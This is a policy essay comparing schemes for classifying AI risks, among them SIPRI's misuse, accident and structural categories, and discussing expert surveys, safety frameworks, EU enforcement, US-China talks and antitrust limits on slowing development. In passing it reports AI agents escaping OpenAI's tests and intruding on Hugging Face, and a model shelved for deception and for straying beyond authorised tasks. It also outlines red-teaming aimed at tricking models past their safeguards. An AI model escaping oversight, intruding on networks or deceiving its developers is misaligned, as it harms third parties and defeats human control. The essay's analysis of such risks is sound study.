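Hendrycks and colleagues pay more attention to organisational failure than SIPRI does. They argue that disasters happen even without malice or strong competition, and one of their examples had serious international consequences. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk because of a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and killed at least 66 people. The following year, the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

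SIPRI would call a similar failure at an AI laboratory an accident. The label would be correct, but it gives an investigator little reason to examine how managers ran the laboratory. With OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, one team had noticed warning signs weeks before the intrusion.

Organisational failures and races are harder to separate than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They describe the Sverdlovsk facility as free from significant competitive pressure, but it was working on weapons during the Cold War. They say much the same of the Challenger disaster, although NASA was struggling to keep up an ambitious launch schedule.

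Critch and Russell's first question highlights harms for which nobody in particular is accountable. Suppose several countries automate their cyber defences with software from different companies, and the programs begin to treat each other's countermeasures as attacks. Each company could truthfully say that its product had worked as designed. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 Flash Crash as a real case of this kind. SIPRI could call such a case structural, but that category also includes mineral shortages and unemployment, so a government could not tell from the label alone that the problem is a lack of accountability.

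Their later questions separate cases that SIPRI groups together. SIPRI can count both criminal and state weaponisation as misuse, although police usually handle the first and the second can start a war. The questions also separate wilful indifference from honest misjudgement, much as the lawyers' scale from intent to pure accident does.

In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, neighbouring governments use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to keep its users engaged by settling small disputes, while the agreements become so complicated that the governments cannot manage without it. Trade declines and wars gradually become more frequent. Because the company meant well, Critch and Russell class the result as "worse than expected". The story is speculative, but it describes how AI could lead to war without anyone using it to launch a cyberattack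 or spread a fake.

Three of the schemes can also identify the AI system itself as the actor. Google DeepMind does this through its misalignment category, Hendrycks and colleagues through rogue AIs, and Slattery and colleagues by recording which entity caused the risk. This matters in a crisis because a government that discovers an intruder in its networks will want to know who sent it. Nobody sent the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. "Accidental" is accurate for that case under SIPRI's definition, but the word could suggest an equipment failure, whereas Hugging Face faced an intruder that was searching for something.

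Slattery and colleagues would also code the incident as happening before deployment, which bears on the European dispute over the research exemption.

A developer could deflect blame by naming the AI system as the cause, even though somebody chose to run the test and decided how closely to monitor it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and that choosing one or the other as the cause is a simplification.

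### What the three categories do better

SIPRI's scheme covers more kinds of AI and smaller harms. Bengio and colleagues and the EU's rules on systemic risk deal only with general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind's paper is limited to harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and Hendrycks and colleagues write about catastrophes. Armed camera drones, which armies use in war every day, fall outside all four because they are too specialised for the first two and too small a danger for the other two.

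Relations between states also have an obvious place in the structural category. The MIT repository has subdomains for weapons and for competition, but none specifically for armed conflict between states, so a reader asking how AI might lead to war would have to piece together the answer from several parts of the list.

The three categories are also easier to use in a meeting, because diplomats can remember them and explain them in a minute. Critch and Russell's questions require knowing what a technology's creators expected, which outsiders may learn only from leaked messages or a court case. SIPRI's definition of misuse depends on the creators' intentions too, but companies usually publish rules about what customers may do with their products.

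Some of these advantages come from SIPRI's subject more than from its categories. Anyone could apply Hendrycks and colleagues' four causes to smaller harms and to specialised AI. The best argument for the three-way scheme is its simplicity. Its users can make up for much of what it hides by also asking whether the organisation was badly run and whether the AI system did something nobody had told it to do.

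### Can a classification be complete without overlap?

A complete classification without overlap is easy to make. Every harm that Critch and Russell consider gets exactly one type, because each question in their scheme has only two answers. They admit that this does not make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be complete and free of overlap, but it would not help anyone understand the harms.

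Their own scheme avoids overlap by stopping at the first answer that settles the type. If a dozen companies together create a dangerous technology and each knows the danger, the answer to the first question places the case under diffusion of responsibility. The scheme never reaches the fourth question, about intent, so the classification leaves out the companies' indifference.

Slattery and colleagues' coding by cause is complete for a different reason, which is that it includes an "other" option. They put 21% of the coded risks there for entity and 25% for timing, and the figures for intent leave about 30%. If these gaps were independent, only about 41% of the risks (0.79 × 0.70 × 0.75) would have a definite answer to all three questions. The true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 70%, depending on how much the gaps overlap.

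They allow domains to overlap in principle but record only the most relevant domain for each risk. Choosing one can be difficult. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts based on the same list, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs both under weapons and cyberattacks and under dangerous capabilities.

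Giving each risk only one label prevents double counting, but it makes the totals depend on borderline judgments, and a reader who looks only under weapons will miss related risks listed elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally tested whether independent users would choose the same labels.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly accepts that its four areas overlap, describing them as "not a categorization". It gives the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help steal a copy of the system, and recommends precautions against both misalignment and misuse in such a case. Overlap does little harm when the aim is to choose precautions, because a developer can use several at once.

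Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it a single label. The dimensions include intent and entity, as well as whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the harm reaches outsiders. This keeps much more information than a single label, but it produces 192 possible combinations, since six dimensions have two possible values and one has three. Even then, Chin has to enter "variable" for three of the seven dimensions of geopolitical risk.

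If a scheme classifies risks by cause, a risk with several causes can fit more than one category. Ranking the causes and classifying each risk by the highest-ranked one removes this overlap but loses information. Giving every combination of causes its own category also removes it, but soon produces too many categories to remember. One label per risk is usually better for statistics, despite the lost detail, but not for an inquiry into a single crisis.

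## What the categories say about priorities and remedies

A government that has sorted AI risks by cause still has to decide which to tackle first. SIPRI asked experts to rate their concern about three types of AI misuse from 0 to 5. Political misuse, which covered surveillance, deception and persuasion, averaged about 4.9, and 14 of 15 experts gave it the highest score. Cyberattacks averaged about 4.4, with the highest score from nine of 15, and physical attacks averaged about 3.7, with the highest score from only one of 14.

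The experts also judged whether generative AI had introduced new threats. Nine of 14 thought it had in the digital domain, 8 of 15 in the political domain and 3 of 11 in the physical domain. Although almost all the experts gave political misuse the highest possible rating for concern, nearly half of those who answered the question about politics thought AI had only extended or altered existing threats.

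The poll's sample was tiny, and the organisers had invited everyone in it. SIPRI does not date the poll, and its consultations ran until 2025, so some answers could be several years old. More importantly, the poll covered only misuse. The experts did not compare misuse with accidents or structural effects, so their answers are no reason to put misuse first.

### Known and speculative risks

The experts SIPRI consulted disputed the severity of misuse but not its likelihood, whereas they disputed both for accidents and structural effects. SIPRI explains this difference by saying that the accident and structural scenarios are "by design, more speculative", because they depend on assumptions about how AI will improve, how people will deploy it and what the consequences will be.

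This comparison is uneven because it sets the beginning of one causal chain against the end of another. The Slovak clip is a known case of misuse, but nobody has shown that a fake recording ever started a war. Competition also has known effects, and SIPRI notes that the release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to ship their own products sooner. (SIPRI dates the release to late 2023, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.) Both chains start with documented events, but their links to war are conjecture. Some misuse is itself speculative, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

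A much larger survey by Saeri and colleagues offers another test of the claim. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may change their minds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. The survey covered the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

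The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The second column gives the closest SIPRI category, and the last column covers a scenario in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Closest category | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
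| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or accidental | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | Accidental | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1%) | 5 to 10% |

All three categories appear in the top five, and only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The intervals overlap too, so the order within the table means little.

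The intervals also allow a rough check on whether experts disagree more about structural risks. An interval around an average gets wider when people disagree more and narrower when more of them answer. Eighty-four experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 68 in competitive dynamics, so the interval for weapons would be narrower if they had disagreed equally. It is wider, at 12.4 percentage points compared with 9.6. The interval for power centralisation, in which 80 experts claimed expertise, is 12.7 points wide. Experts were therefore about as divided over the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks as from power centralisation, and more divided than over the chance of one from competitive dynamics. SIPRI expected disagreement about the severity of misuse, but less than this.

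The percentages are too uncertain to justify their decimal places. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would allow for a true figure of 2% where the experts estimated 20%.

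The risks also overlap. If competition leads a company to release an unsafe model and someone uses it to black out a continent, the same disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. One expert changed the scores for competition after considering that companies cutting corners could lead to several kinds of severe harm. Combining the percentages would therefore be a mistake. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more, but the experts were not asked whether they agreed with that figure.

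In a separate question, every participant chose three top concerns from the whole list. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and deliberate disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Competitive dynamics ranked outside the top five, which suggests that people who study competition worry about it more than their colleagues.

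The study does not measure the danger of war either, because a financial crash that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe. But it gives little support for always putting misuse first. A government would do better to ask how likely each risk is, how much harm it could do and how much the government can do about it. The experts did not directly answer the last question.

### Whose worries count

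Any such ranking depends on who answers. SIPRI found a familiarity bias among the experts it consulted. AI researchers tended to stress what a new model could do for an attacker, while specialists in the affected field compared it with earlier technologies and saw less change. Experts and organisations from the Global North most often raised loss of control and the replacement of human workers. Those from the Global South, or who studied it, often prioritised the inequality and environmental damage that AI already causes. In the Delphi study, 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

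Funding also influences which risks researchers study. By some accounts, foundations such as Open Philanthropy and Longview gave $110–130 million in 2024 for work on speculative catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and critics say this draws researchers away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Public funding can narrow research too. The EU's mandate for the project behind the poll mentioned only misuse, which may be why nobody polled the experts on anything else.

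Governments also change their minds about what counts as a danger. Armed camera drones are SIPRI's clearest example of physical misuse, but several European countries became less concerned about armies using civilian technology after Russia invaded Ukraine. SIPRI reports that the European Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects in its next research programme, which starts in 2028.

SIPRI does not think these disagreements need to delay action. It points out that experts have argued over every major technology, and that those it consulted all wanted developers to behave responsibly. It also cites Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and argues that companies can and should address known and speculative risks at the same time. That advice is reasonable for Google but less useful to the small companies SIPRI interviewed, which had few or no staff for this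 work, or to a foreign ministry with two people working on AI.

### Has progress slowed?

In 2025, one reason to treat loss of control and large structural effects as remote was a forecast that AI progress would slow. According to SIPRI, sceptics such as Yann LeCun predicted this because they expected developers to run short of training data, data centres to take too long to build and need too much power and water, and language models to remain unreliable unless researchers combined them with new methods.

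A year later, progress has sped up, and a shortage of data has evidently not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI. The research organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991.

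A shortage of computing power has not stopped the industry so far either. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

The point about reliability has held up better. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Unreliability may limit attackers less than it limits office use, though, because an attacker can often tolerate many failed attempts.

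Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because organisations adopt AI slowly, so their case does not depend on slow progress in the laboratory. The economic evidence so far fits their view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Slow adoption would make some structural risks less urgent, especially mass unemployment and dependence on AI, because both require millions of people to change how they work. It would do much less to reduce the risk from software that tracks missile launchers, because that software needs only one government as a customer. Slow adoption would not slow a race between developers either, and it would not have prevented agents from escaping OpenAI's tests, because those agents had no customers.

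### One cure for three problems

SIPRI recommends responsible innovation for all three categories of risk, and sums up this advice as "different diagnostics, same cure". It argues that the method could prevent or reduce most of these risks because it does not assume any particular technology or danger.

Benchmarking, one of the two main ways leading AI companies evaluate their models, resembles a written exam. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, biologists write a large set of questions with known answers, ranging from undergraduate material to specialist knowledge. Another AI system can mark the answers, so the company can cheaply repeat the exam and compare models. But poor questions make the results unreliable. A model may also do well because the questions and answers were in its training data, and a high score does not show how deep its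 knowledge is.

In red-teaming, experts, or sometimes another AI system, pose as a malicious user, ask follow-up questions and try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. After the developers fix a weakness, the testers can try again. This takes time, money and imagination. OpenAI found that the experts who tested GPT-4 varied in creativity, motivation and skill. With earlier models, the company had prepared for malicious code and misleading political content, but then found users who wanted to advertise dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies.

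Developers can use the results to change the model or restrict who uses it and how. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect when someone has mounted a weapon on one. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

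All of this suits misuse well. It also suits one kind of accident, the failure, because a test that finds a weakness attackers could exploit may also find ordinary faults. SIPRI concedes that people who look for only one set of risks will not automatically deal with the others. This matters because most of its own examples of company practice concern misuse.

Developers' technical measures are less suited to structural risks. A company can use a benchmark to learn whether its model can do a junior accountant's work, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs or how they will vote afterwards. Good engineering increases the risk from the missile-tracking software, because the rival state has more to fear from a program that works reliably. A responsible developer could decline to build it, but another might build it anyway.

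### Where collective rules come in

Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that when a situation pushes people towards risky choices, coordinating a change in everyone's behaviour is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* left structural risks out of its technical plan because each often needs its own approach, and many require new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create. This position is close to the opposite of "same cure", although Dragan co-wrote the paper.

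According to the paper, technical work could still help indirectly. If developers learn to train models reliably towards any goal, legislators could require models to follow standards that nobody can write down exactly, such as taking reasonable care. Otherwise, they could require only what engineers know how to specify.

SIPRI is closer to this position than its slogan suggests, because it also finds that self-governance will not be enough unless governments set minimum standards. As far as competition between developers is concerned, responsible innovation and government standards are compatible. The first describes what careful developers do, and the second stops careless ones from gaining by doing less, as the fine did in the two-developer game.

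The conflict is real for the harms that would remain even if every developer were careful. Well-tested products can still put people out of work, concentrate wealth or reveal the location of a rival's missiles. The remedies are employment policy, competition law and arms control, over which a company's safety team has little influence.

The Delphi study gives some support to this division. The experts estimated that practical mitigation would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%, and the chance from power centralisation from 18% to 11%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; and environmental harm. SIPRI would probably call the last three structural. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies developing AI are often the best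 placed to capture its benefits.

These figures do not measure how well responsible innovation works by itself, because the experts imagined efforts by governments as well as companies. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so one expert may have had a reporting form in mind and another a licensing system. They also point out that risks with a high starting figure had further to fall. But that cannot explain why competition fell more than power, since power started slightly higher.

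An expert who was optimistic about competition suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum standards and police its members. The expert was less sure what would work between countries.

Resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, is another candidate for a remedy that works whatever the cause. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and to promote the spread of AI. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computer network can cope with an extortionist, a faulty software update or a runaway AI agent, and nobody has to predict which will come. Resilience covers misuse and accidents at least as well as responsible innovation does, and it protects people from developers who take no precautions. It would not reassure a government that fears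 its missiles are vulnerable. Promoting the spread of AI could also weaken resilience if hospitals and banks adopt systems faster than they prepare for them to fail.

### Who should act

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who was responsible for dealing with each risk, with responsibility covering who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. The experts rated developers of general-purpose models and governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible for nearly all 24 risks. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave the affected public much less responsibility. The people with the most power to prevent harm therefore often suffer little of it, which economists call moral hazard.

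One expert disagreed with blaming developers for unemployment, arguing that a chatbot's maker is no more responsible for lost call-centre jobs than makers of solar panels are for lost coal-mining jobs. In the expert's view, the call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots should be held responsible. This is a disagreement about fairness, so more research would not settle it.

The high rating for governments also needs qualifying, because the study's definition of competitive dynamics includes "state-like actors" as well as companies among the competitors. A government can regulate competition between its own companies, but it is itself a competitor when countries compete with each other.

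### What companies have promised

SIPRI lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many leading developers had committed to writing such documents at a summit in Seoul in 2024. All twelve companies treat misuse as a priority, whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons. This is partly because misuse suits a format in which a company names a dangerous ability, tests for it and promises safeguards if the model has it. Even then, the companies struggle to say when a model "significantly" helps someone who wants a biological weapon.

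Companies can also weaken or drop their own commitments. Saeri and colleagues, who warn that self-regulation may fail, cite a 2026 article in *Time* reporting that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. SIPRI describes earlier examples, including decisions by Meta and YouTube in 2025 to loosen restrictions on their services after the US administration changed.

Some internal standards do restrain companies, over accidental risks as well as misuse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which SIPRI would class as accidental risks. The delay was short, since a successor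 came out in November. Still, holding back a flagship product puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, and the two-developer game would not have predicted it.

### European enforcement

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). SIPRI's November 2025 report described the EU's requirements as voluntary, with no fines for companies that ignored them. That was true of the code of practice, which companies may choose to sign.

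For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. A company that expects to dominate a new industry might be willing to pay that. Losing access to the European market would be harder to accept, so the power to restrict a model is probably the better deterrent.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what a collective norm needs: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means of monitoring it, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses it. The EU now has some version of all four for companies that sell there. SIPRI complained that the code of practice gave little concrete guidance on how to evaluate models, so it is still unclear exactly where the line is. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents may help clarify this.

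None of the code's systemic risks is structural, so a company could comply fully and still contribute to unemployment or an arms race. The Act does reduce one structural risk indirectly, because every company that wants European customers has to meet the same requirements and so gains less by skimping on tests. It cannot constrain competing governments in this way.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

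The United States and China began talking about that competition in 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

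The two governments meet at most the first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's conditions. They agree that a problem exists, but they have published no limit, no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for violations. A rule about human involvement would be especially hard to monitor, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or merely approved it.

The incident channel needs much less agreement and may be the more useful of the two. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's network by mistake, Washington could tell Beijing before it concluded that it was under attack. This would help only if the company had already noticed the intrusion and Beijing believed the message. The channel would address the consequences of accidents but not the underlying rivalry.

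Both kinds of agreement have precedents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies at sea. The same year they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite it as proof that rivals can cooperate over a destabilising technology. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. However, both sides could count missile interceptors fairly easily, and nobody has found an equally simple way to measure what an AI model can do.

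### The antitrust obstacle

If governments are slow to act, companies could try to agree among themselves to slow AI development, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work need not wait for one.

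The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. American law does not normally punish companies just for acting alike, and it generally protects those that ask the government for regulation, even when they ask together. So if several chief executives say in public that AI should slow down, that may fall well short of a conspiracy.

An actual agreement would carry more legal risk, even if it was well-intentioned. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The court rejected the engineers' defence that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. It might also reject a safety defence from AI developers who privately agreed to delay their models. The jointly owned insurance company could face legal trouble too if it used its minimum standards to keep members' products off the market.

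Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety research and common standards, and SIPRI recommends more of this cooperation. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which conversations are safe, but it probably would not let companies agree to slow down.

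The law therefore hinders some remedies much more than others. A company can on its own filter its training data, test for faults or hold back a model. But it cannot slow a race alone, because customers may move to a rival, and it takes a legal risk if it agrees with that rival to slow down. A statute binding every developer would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not conspired.
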